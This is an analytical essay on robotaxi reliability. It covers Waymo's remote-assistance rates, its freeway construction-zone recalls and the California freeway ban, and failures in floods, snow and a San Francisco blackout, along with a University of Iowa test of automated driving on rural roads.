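Senator Markey's office asked Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, how often its vehicles need remote assistance. Interiano (2026), replying for the company in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". But California already required robotaxi companies to report a related number. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) extended the state's reporting rules to cover cars that stop when they should be moving, after complaints that robotaxis had blocked traffic, public transit and emergency crews.

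In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and had 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car, according to Hubbard. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles. The rate was also 4.9 in the second quarter.

These are probably the "stoppage events" in the CPUC's rules, which Waymo (2026) described in a filing as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If so, the count leaves out questions that an assistant answers within seconds. It also leaves out questions that the car settles before anyone replies, which Waymo told Markey are the vast majority. But the count may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, and Waymo argues that it isn't always possible to tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. So 4.9 does not measure how often cars call for help or how often the software fails.

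The number is still useful for estimating how many cars one assistant could look after. Suppose that 2,100 cars, roughly the size of the Bay Area and Los Angeles fleets together, drove all of California's miles. Each car then covered about 170 miles a day and had a little over 0.8 assisted stops. Suppose also that each stop takes an assistant five minutes, and that assistants are busy only half the time, so that somebody is free when several cars need help at once. One desk staffed around the clock then provides 720 minutes of help a day, enough for about 170 cars. If each stop takes ten minutes, one desk can cover about 85.

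Waymo's actual ratio in February 2026 was much lower, at about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. Handling long stops is evidently only part of the job. Assistants also answer short questions, check whether cars are clean and deal with collisions, and some must be available for surges like the one during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

Even at that ratio, remote assistance is cheap. Staffing seventy desks around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week. At an assumed $30 an hour, that costs about $350,000, or less than a dollar for each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo was giving at the time. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, so the real cost may well be lower.

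A taxi company could therefore survive if the rate of stops never fell. A flat rate would matter more if driverless cars took over most driving. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, that much driving would mean about 16 billion stops a year. If each stop took ten paid minutes, handling them would require about 1.3 million full-time workers.

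Driving without riders is a more immediate expense. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Total miles rose by 18 percent while rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, and that the service may still have been recovering from a pause in freeway driving. Because cars also get stuck when empty, the extra miles raised the number of assisted stops per 100 rides from about 3.3 to about 4.

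### What the flat rate means

Waymo's rate of assisted stops stayed at 4.9 for two quarters, which might look like the beginning of a stall. Its total driverless experience grew by about a fifth between those quarters. Under the power-law model, the rate would have fallen to about 4.5 with *s* = 2, or 4.6 with *s* = 1.5, if it had followed the unseen share. The count includes more than 160,000 stops, so chance alone could not hide a drop of that size.

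But most of these stops probably come from common situations, since they happen to each car nearly every day. For example, a delivery truck may block a narrow street, and a car cannot pass it no matter how much experience it has. If such cases make up most of the count, the rate of stops could stay flat even as the cars steadily improved at handling rare situations.

The driving also changed between the two quarters. Freeway service returned gradually from late July, and the share of empty miles rose. Waymo's approved territory in California expanded in August, but the published data don't include how much driving took place in the new areas. Any of these changes could have hidden an improvement or a decline. Waymo can also change how readily its cars ask for help, and it told Markey that the cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed.

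In the same letter, Waymo wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time and that it expected this to continue, but it gave no figures. The California data don't support this claim, but they cover only two quarters and probably count only the longest stops, so they don't contradict it either. Collisions, counting every contact however minor, fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles between the two quarters, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Assisted stops are about 800 times as common as collisions, so the two rates need not change together.

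The rate would be a much better test if the CPUC published it by cause, and separately for districts that Waymo has served for at least a year. If the rate in those districts stayed flat for several years, excluding blocked streets, that would be strong evidence of a stall.

### Tesla and Apollo Go

Tesla's robotaxi service also covers large areas, but less data is available on how well it works. After an expansion in October 2026, its Houston zone was about 250 square miles, according to Lambert, while Waymo's was about 50 at the start of September. Zone size doesn't measure how many cars serve the area or how often they need help. In California, Tesla offers rides under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong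 to Waymo*. The permit does not require the quarterly reports that Waymo has to file, so there is no Tesla figure to compare with the 4.9.

The two companies also use their remote staff differently. Tesla told Markey that its operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never been used outside training.

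Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is closer to Waymo in scale. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 in its busiest week that October. Around the same time, Waymo was giving about 240,000 rides a week in California alone. These figures are a year old, and ride counts don't measure safety, but they make it less likely that driverless taxis in mapped cities depend on something specific to Waymo or American streets.

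## Freeway construction zones, May to November 2026

Crash rates and counts of assisted stops combine many kinds of failure, but in 2026 Waymo had to report one kind separately because its cars kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The filings document this rare case from its discovery to a ban.

Waymo opened freeways to some paying riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, as announced in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). It had spent more than a year testing on freeways with employees and their guests aboard, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Miami and Austin followed, and by November 2026 freeways were open in five of Waymo's 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

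### The entries in April and May

Waymo described 13 entries into closed freeway zones in a recall report to NHTSA, the federal regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. The next day, a Waymo safety committee began reviewing the entries, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

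On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into active construction. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) that week wrote that their car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo suspended its freeway service on May 19.

Waymo blamed the Phoenix entries on a failure to recognize the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones. If a truck ahead brakes hard and the only clear space is beyond a row of cones, briefly swerving through them can be right, but continuing at speed as if the closed lane were open is a mistake. Waymo did not identify the other hazards or say how many cars each cause explained.

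### The June repair

On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns all of its cars, so the recall consisted of a public safety defect report and a software update, rather than the usual repair visits by owners. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received in mid-June, Waymo promised better software but had not finished a remedy. In the meantime, it kept the cars off freeways.

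According to the July 2 version, Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that entered one.

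Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix, for people who had joined a list in the app. Waymo said the service would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. Waymo credited routing changes and "advanced scene recognition", according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

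The 34 days between June 25 and July 29 were too few to show much about a failure this rare. By the rule of three, 34 days without an entry rule out only rates higher than one day with an entry in every 11. The 13 reported entries fell on three dates in the 188 days after freeway service opened. At that rate, the old software would have had a better than even chance of going 34 days without an entry. Waymo can also use simulators and closed courses, with the limits that Koopman described.

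### Why the repair did not hold

Waymo filed another recall in November, reporting eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The first eight presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5, and may include the car that tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day.

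Engineers can quickly fix the known cases of a fault like this by loading a list of planned closures for cars to avoid and adjusting the software until it handles recordings of the 13 entries correctly. This works for closures that resemble the old ones. Alternatively, they can improve the car's general ability to infer that a stretch of road is closed from what is in front of it. A car needs this ability when a crew starts two hours early, when a truck has scattered the cones, or when patrol cars are holding back traffic without cones.

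The June remedy included both kinds of fix. The list of planned closures covers only known cases. Ranking construction zones above other hazards helps only after the software has recognized a zone. Better recognition could carry over to unfamiliar closures, but how far depends on how varied the training examples were.

Several explanations fit the autumn entries. The new closures may have looked different from the old ones, or the cars may have detected them too late to stay out. A later software release may have weakened the repair. The fleet may also have encountered many more closures, in which case 11 entries could have occurred even if the software had improved considerably.

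Waymo's count starts on October 1. If the fleet really had no entries in August and September, something probably changed around October, such as the software or the cars. The November recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall left out. But if Waymo simply chose to start counting then, the date isn't evidence of a change.

Waymo has not disclosed most of what an outsider would need to choose between these explanations:

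- how many miles its cars have driven on freeways, and how many closures they passed correctly;
- which software and which generation of car were involved in each autumn entry, and whether the cause was the same as in May;
- what tests the June software passed before public rides returned;
- whether remote staff advised any of the cars before or during an entry;
- what the "other events" were that its safety committee considered in May besides the seven Bay Area entries.

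### Shared weaknesses and shared repairs

At least 18 of the 24 reported entries happened on just four dates. We should expect this from cars that run nearly the same software. Suppose 200 human drivers pass a confusing closure, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into it. The chance that seven or more do so is about 2 in a billion. Real drivers are not fully independent, since they follow one another and the same crooked line of cones can confuse many of them, but when one Waymo misreads a closure, the next one probably will too.

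This is a correlated failure, in which one weakness affects many copies of a system at the same time. The danger therefore comes in bursts, with several cars driving at speed past the same crew on one night. Because the 24 entries fall into a few clusters, they contain much less information than 24 independent ones would, so the similar totals for spring and autumn do not show that the underlying rate stayed the same.

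When one car mistakenly ends up among construction trucks, a connected fleet could keep all its other cars off that stretch within seconds. Three Waymo cars still entered the closure on November 5. Perhaps Waymo had no such warning system, the warning came too late, or the cars were too close together for it to help.

One repair can also reach every car, as it did within 13 days in June, while nobody can retrain a country's human drivers that quickly. The clearest example of both effects is a fault Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing lights, then move off before the lights went out or the stop arm folded in.

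The fault came from a software release dated August 20, 2025, in which Waymo engineers changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. As a result of the change, cars waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road for it. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22.

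Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in cars passing stopped buses. They sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The episode lasted eight weeks, with 12 citations and no collisions. A human driver might keep a bad habit around school buses for decades, but that habit would not spread to 3,000 other drivers in a few weeks.

The correction removed one cause of the behavior, but others remained possible, including the bad advice from a remote agent that federal investigators found in another school-bus case. Koopman's complaint that extra training had not made the cars reliable around school buses is about the behavior as a whole. A company can therefore truthfully report that it fixed a defect while the public still sees the same mistake.

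The school-bus fault also resembles the second explanation for the May entries. In each, the software ranked two sensible goals wrongly. It put clearing the way for a bus above staying still, and avoiding a freeway hazard above keeping out of a construction zone. Such conflicts are a plausible source of rare failures, because a system with 30 goals has 435 pairs of them, and some pairs may conflict only in scenes that a test fleet seldom encounters.

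### Is the list of recalls shrinking?

The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The first two concerned towed vehicles and utility poles. Two more filed in November brought the total to eight, six of them since May 2025.

| Filed | Behavior | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Low-speed collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | Software, released in November 2024 |
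| December 2025 | Moving off before a stopped school bus had finished | 3,067 | Software, installed before the filing |
| May 2026 | Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions first, software to follow |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, software in development |
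| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software, installed before the filing |

Waymo's recalls have increased along with the distance its fleet drives, so the rate per mile is about the same as before. The number of vehicles recalled rose 3.7-fold from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the filing about gates and chains, to the recalls of November 2026. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had filed six recalls in about 271 million driverless miles, or one per 45 million. Since then it has filed two more in what was probably 80 to 100 million miles, given that the fleet drives four million or more a week.

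However, two recalls are too few to show a trend. If the true rate had halved, a period of that length would still have two or more recalls about a quarter of the time. One recall may also cover a single event or 13. Waymo files many of its recalls voluntarily, so a company that reports its faults more readily will have a longer list. The cars had handled stopped buses better before the update, so the school-bus recall is not a case of a fleet running into new situations.

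Counting new kinds of failure separately from repeats is more useful. Under the power-law model with *s* = 2, the number of kinds a fleet has encountered grows with the square root of its mileage. Going from 271 million miles to about 360 million would add roughly 15 percent, or about one new kind to the six on the list. Waymo's police-signal recall involved one new kind. New kinds of failure at this pace are compatible with steady progress, because each covers a smaller share of the driving.

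Repeats are more worrying, because the model is based on the assumption that repairs last. The closed-lane recall in November covers nearly the same behavior as the one in June, and it came after a remedy had reached every car. So far this is the one clear repeat among eight recalls, or one of two if we count the continuing trouble with school buses.

### The California ban

The California DMV made its November 11 freeway order public on November 17, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that recurring entries into active construction zones made Waymo's freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety".

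Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market on the same day but is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Groveman said the restrictions will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The DMV has set no date for lifting them. Rivers reported that Waymo was still developing a remedy at the end of November.

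One argument against the order is that neither November incident injured anybody. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", and its injury-crash rate on city streets is far below the human benchmark. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and no state responds by banning all of them from its freeways. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries, because some riders will travel in human-driven cars instead. But Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so nobody outside the company can check whether its cars are safer there.

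The lack of known injuries in the 24 reported entries is also weak evidence that such entries are safe. By the rule of three, the chance of injury could still be as high as about one in eight per entry, and the clustering makes even that limit less reliable. At the autumn pace, the fleet would enter closed lanes about 100 times a year. If 1 percent of those entries ended with a car hitting a worker, this would happen about once a year, to people who never agreed to take part.

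The DMV's order is fairly narrow, because it leaves the street service running. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that allow this kind of targeted limit on location, speed, weather or fleet size. The DMV could have barred cars only from roads with planned work, but that would not have covered the traffic break. Waymo had also tried limited restrictions after the Phoenix entries in April, and four weeks later seven cars drove into construction in another region.

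The ban looks justified on the public evidence, mainly because Waymo had already told regulators that it had fixed the problem. However, the DMV has published no numerical standard for success. The tests with specialists could provide one. If the cars correctly handled 3,000 different closures in a row without the specialist stepping in, Waymo could show, without endangering a road crew, that they enter fewer than about 1 in 1,000 closures. It would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major release, because an update introduced the school-bus fault.

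## Snow, floods and power cuts

Snow, floods and power cuts affect every car in a city on the same day, while a closed freeway lane affects only the few cars that reach it. The arithmetic of rare events assumed that trials fail independently, which is wrong here. If a fleet works perfectly on 360 days a year and fails completely on the other five, its average reliability is nearly 99 percent, but on each of those five days the city has hundreds of stuck cars to deal with.

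### What snow changes

Snow changes even common driving situations. It covers lane markings and curbs, which matters less to a car with a detailed map. But drivers tend to follow the tire tracks ahead of them, and after a heavy snowfall two marked lanes can become a single pair of ruts in the middle. A car that kept to its mapped lane would then be in the wrong place. Plows also push snow into banks that narrow the road by several feet, so pedestrians may walk where cars normally drive.

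Falling snow also makes the sensors less effective. Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, picks up reflections from flakes near the car, and less of its light reaches objects behind them. Cameras lose contrast when the road, the sky and the parked cars are all white. Radar works better through snow but gives a coarser picture. Ice on a sensor's cover can block it completely.

Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the friction between tire and road. With typical friction values, a car going 30 mph needs about 43 feet on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.7), 150 feet on packed snow (*μ* = 0.2) and 300 feet on ice (*μ* = 0.1). To stop within 43 feet, it could go no faster than 16 mph on the snow or 11 mph on the ice. Software can follow this formula more consistently than most people,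 but it has to estimate the friction before it needs to brake, and a wet road can look much like an icy one.

### Waymo's winter program

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company sorts winter conditions into categories, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and collects driving data on them. By October 2025, its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Engineers use the data to train software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that adjusts speed and braking when the car detects low traction. Each car also shares the weather conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in its city.

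Waymo then tests the system on roads, in simulation and on closed courses, where it checks how the cars handle losing their grip on ice. The simulations include a freak snowfall in New Orleans. Finally, Waymo sets the conditions in which its cars will operate in each city, so it plans for suspensions in bad weather.

The sixth-generation vehicles have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system, which should keep cameras, radar and lidar clear of ice without the car having to pull over. Lanes hidden by snow and road edges moved by it are mainly a problem for the software. Waymo says the software also uses cues from other road users.

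Tens of thousands of miles is very little evidence by the standards of road safety. Even 90,000 miles without a serious error would rule out only errors more frequent than one in 30,000 miles, while American driving results in about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. Simulation can make up some of the difference, but it probably works better for skidding, where the physics is well known, than for predicting how people will behave on a half-plowed street.

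Denver is the first city with regular heavy snow where the public can ride in a driverless Waymo. The company began testing there in September 2025 (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*), so it had a winter of local experience before the service opened. The service opened to selected users of the app on September 1, 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*), and it covers most of the city.

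*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that the company had begun driverless testing there by early October. The company also plans to operate in Minneapolis. Both cities are harder tests than Denver, where the sun often melts snow within days and a taxi service could wait out most storms. In Minneapolis, snow can lie for weeks.

Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras alone, had also appeared in Detroit by November, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Tesla is betting that using only cameras will make large fleets more affordable. People drive in snow using only their eyes, so cameras may be enough in principle. The argument for Waymo's costlier mix of sensors is that when snow blocks one kind, another may still work. Both companies still had the Michigan winter ahead of them, and neither approach has proved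 itself there.

### Floods

A flood in San Antonio, Texas, led to Waymo's May 2026 recall. On April 20, the water swept an empty Waymo into a creek. The car had detected the water, so the main fault was in how it responded. High water had caught another Waymo in the city about two weeks earlier, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

Waymo suspended its San Antonio service and elsewhere relied on its interim remedy, the restrictions on faster roads. NHTSA's letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

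Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. Quartz (2026) reported that an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and sat there for about an hour before the company recovered it. AJC (2026) reported that a videographer for the city's main newspaper spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute trip, and that her car got stuck three times. Waymo said that no other car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had delayed only "a handful."

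The interim remedy depended partly on advance warning of floods, but in Atlanta the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. By May 21, Waymo had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was still closed, which brought the total to five of the company's 11 cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

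Waymo resumed service in Atlanta within days, but not in San Antonio until September. By then, it had made its weather alerts faster and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Waymo's cars still had trouble when a storm hit San Francisco on November 18, 2026. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At about 10:20 that morning, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that it was blocking one of the few lanes other cars could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over about ten times in an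 hour and a half. Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service at around 11 a.m.

Stopping in front of water is much better than driving into it. But the stop may not mean that the April fault is gone, since the recall concerned faster roads and Oak Street is an ordinary city street. The car also still could not judge, as many drivers around it could, that one lane was shallow enough to use. People get this wrong too, and firefighters rescued two of them from cars elsewhere in the city that morning.

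Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. Forecasters expected very heavy rain and unusually high tides, and the mayor had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of the city's traffic signals. Robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, which made traffic jams worse.

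Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks in its early days as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

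As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars could take a district-wide power cut into account and proceed more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for police and firefighters.

The number of crossings gives only limited reassurance, because Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many blocked traffic. But the update does address the cause. In a blackout, cars at hundreds of intersections need nearly the same guidance, so one answer sent to all of them can replace hundreds of separate ones. Only another large outage can test how well this works.

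### When every car needs help at once

Remote assistance needs few staff because cars normally need help at different times. Under the earlier assumptions of about 0.8 assisted stops per car per day and five minutes per stop, a fleet of 3,000 would keep about eight assistants busy on average. If the stops were independent, the standard deviation would be about three, the square root of eight. Waymo's 70 assistants on duty could easily cover this demand.

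In a blackout, many cars need help at once. Suppose 300 cars are driving in the dark part of a city, each drives for an average of eight minutes before it needs an answer, and the company can spare 20 assistants. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants can give 40 a minute. The cars need about 35, so the assistants can keep up, with roughly 20 cars waiting for an answer at any time.

Now suppose that gridlock and police directing traffic by hand make the scenes harder to read, so each answer takes a minute. The assistants can then give only 20 answers a minute, and each of the 300 cars gets one every 15 minutes. A car drives for eight of those minutes and stands still for the other seven, so about 140 cars are blocking the road at any moment. They add to the gridlock, which can slow the next answers further.

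These numbers are invented, but they show how a service that is coping can collapse without any new fault in the cars. Shortly after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company might sort and assign requests badly, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Answering a car in the middle of a jam doesn't help until the car in front moves, so the staff need to know which cars are blocking which.

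Smith also considered whether the outage had cut the wireless links, or whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports a backlog but doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A disaster that leaves a car needing help can also take down the phone network the car uses to get it.

Smith's most basic objection is that if the car waits in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop, it should arguably count as level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4.

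A company could try to solve the problem by hiring more people. Giving each of the roughly 1,200 cars in the Bay Area its own assistant around the clock, at the $30 an hour assumed earlier, would cost about $6 million a week. That is about $12 for each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides nationwide, compared with less than a dollar for the 70 desks. Staff on call would cost less, but they would have to start work within minutes, possibly in the middle of the same storm. Reducing the number of questions or taking cars off the road early makes more sense, and Waymo has done both.

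### Who pays for a suspension

Waymo has suspended its San Francisco service at least four times in the past year. Besides the pauses already described, it stopped for a flash flood warning on December 25, 2025, five days after the blackout, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Two weeks of such pauses a year would remove about 4 percent of the company's operating days, and its cars would be safe in their depots.

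A driverless taxi service that is available 96 percent of the time can work well as a taxi but be a poor replacement for a car. For now, riders can cope with the two weeks a year when it is down because most vehicles still have human drivers, so they have other ways to travel. But a household that has sold its car, or someone who cannot drive and needs dialysis three times a week, would have to keep a second way of getting around all year to cover those two weeks.

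The problem would grow if driverless cars took over most travel and most people stopped driving, because a citywide suspension could then leave them unable to evacuate. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that account for both mass dependence on automated vehicles and overwhelmed remote staff. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended studying how a loss of driving skill would affect evacuations.

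It is fairer to judge a robotaxi service by whether it runs in weather in which other people still go to work than by whether it runs in every storm. When a mayor asks everyone to stay home, parking the fleet is sensible and inconveniences riders little. Smith accepted the May suspensions as a short-term measure but told Bloomberg that "the world also needs to function in inclement weather."

### Solved or only avoided

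By that test, Waymo has solved some of the problem since California approved its full San Francisco service in 2023. Waymo says its cars drive successfully in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. They can also cross an intersection where the traffic signal is dark, although a citywide outage is harder to handle. Waymo still relies heavily on keeping its cars away from floods and widespread snow, and its California operating domain excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread.

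Avoidance also slows learning. In the power-law model, a system improves by meeting new situations, which a parked car doesn't do. A fleet could drive another billion miles in good weather and get little better at handling deep water. Smith thinks Waymo needs more data on floods, and that collecting it will probably take a lot of driving, perhaps with people at the wheel. Waymo has done something similar for snow. Floods are harder to practice in because they are brief and local, and because deep water is too dangerous for test drivers.

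Counting the hours in each city when Waymo suspended service but human taxi drivers kept working would show whether Waymo is improving. If that number falls in Denver over several winters, snow will only have delayed Waymo there. If it stays the same while the fleet and service area grow, Waymo will have expanded without becoming able to operate in snow.

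## Rural roads and long-haul trucks

Rural America is the largest area of the country without robotaxi service. Snowstorms interrupt service in cities temporarily, but rural areas go without it all year. *Automated Vehicles in Rural America* (Carney, Johnson Kaiser and Ahmad, 2023) reports that rural areas hold about one in five Americans and 68 percent of the country's lane miles. (A mile of two-lane road counts as two lane miles.) Robotaxis may be missing there because the driving is too hard for them, which would be evidence about the long tail. Or there may be too few customers, in which case companies would keep robotaxis in cities even if the cars could drive anywhere.

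### What is hard about a country road

A rural road may carry a combine harvester, a horse-drawn buggy and an 18-wheel truck at different speeds. Many rural roads have no lane markings or curbs, and some are gravel. Carney and colleagues cite an analysis of 2020 crashes that found the risk of dying was 62 percent higher on a rural road than on an urban one for a trip of the same length.

A car with a detailed map can drive without lane markings, but someone has to make and update the map. Axios' *AVs need new tech to navigate beyond densely mapped cities* (2019) reported that rural roads are harder to map because their surfaces vary, and that companies have less reason to map them because they carry less traffic. Rural areas have about 8.5 times as many lane miles per resident as the rest of the country. If mapping a mile costs the same everywhere, mapping rural areas costs about 8.5 times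 as much per resident.

The car also has to know its position on the map to within a few inches. The University of Minnesota's *Seeking solutions to the unique challenges of AVs on rural roads* describes tests in which a pair of satellite antennas located a vehicle to within 0.1 meters, accurately enough to steer by. But the vehicle lost the satellite signal completely several times under dense trees or near buildings, and the antennas are expensive.

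Weak mobile coverage can also cut a driverless taxi off from its remote staff. It then has to solve any problem alone or stop, and on a country highway it may have to stop in a lane where traffic approaches at 55 mph.

### Forty-seven miles of Iowa

The University of Iowa used a federal grant to test automation on rural roads. Its project, Automated Driving Systems for Rural America, fitted a Ford shuttle bus with sensors and drove it 80 times around a 47-mile loop between late 2021 and May 2023, always with a safety driver at the wheel. The loop included interstate, two-lane highways, small towns, unmarked pavement and gravel. The bus ran Apollo, an open-source system from Baidu. Omar Ahmad, deputy director of the institute that ran the project, said in the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health's podcast *What's Happening with Automated Driving Systems on Rural Roadways* (2025) that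 companies like Google, GM and Tesla would never give their technology to a public institution.

On gravel roads, local drivers keep to the middle, where the surface is firm, and move right only when someone comes the other way. Software written for pavement keeps to the right edge, where the stones are loose, and Ahmad said that in bad weather this could pull a vehicle off the road. After the team shifted the lane in its map about 18 inches to the left, the shuttle covered 99 percent of its gravel miles under automation over ten drives in October 2022, according to *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024).

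Meeting other vehicles on gravel was harder, because the lidar did not detect them early enough for the shuttle to move over in time. The shuttle met only two in the ten drives. It passed a large truck autonomously, but the safety driver took over when a pickup approached on a curving hill in glaring light.

The last 20 drives, in spring 2023, used automation on the whole loop. The table combines the October results for unmarked roads with the results of these 20 drives, which come from Carney (2024), *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report*.

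| Part of the route | Completed under automation |
|---|---|
| Gravel road, October 2022 | 99% of miles |
| Unmarked paved road, October 2022 | 99% of miles |
| Each class of public road, spring 2023 | more than 90% of miles |
| Four-way stops, spring 2023 | 112 of 120 |
| Turns into 55 mph traffic at three junctions, spring 2023 | 33 of 60 |

The shuttle drove itself for more than 98 percent of the distance in those 20 drives, but safety drivers still took over 259 times in about 960 miles, or once every 3.7 miles. Many of these takeovers were probably just cautious. But if one in 1,000 prevented an injury, the shuttle would have injured someone about every 3,700 miles without a safety driver, around 350 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

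Few of the takeovers involved anything rare. The largest group, 52, happened when the shuttle was turning with other vehicles approaching, and the lidar often detected vehicles too late. A car at 55 mph covers about 80 feet a second, so if the shuttle needs eight seconds to complete a turn and pick up speed, it has to detect that car about 650 feet away. Another 32 takeovers were for unsafe lane changes, 27 were for vehicles parked in the shuttle's lane, and one was for gravel.

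The log lists 24 named reasons for taking over, four of which came up only once. By the Good-Turing method, the chance that the next takeover would have a new reason was roughly 1.5 percent. Even if each of the 13 takeovers logged as "other" had its own reason, the chance would be under 7 percent. The shuttle was still failing at common cases, and rare ones had so far caused little of the trouble.

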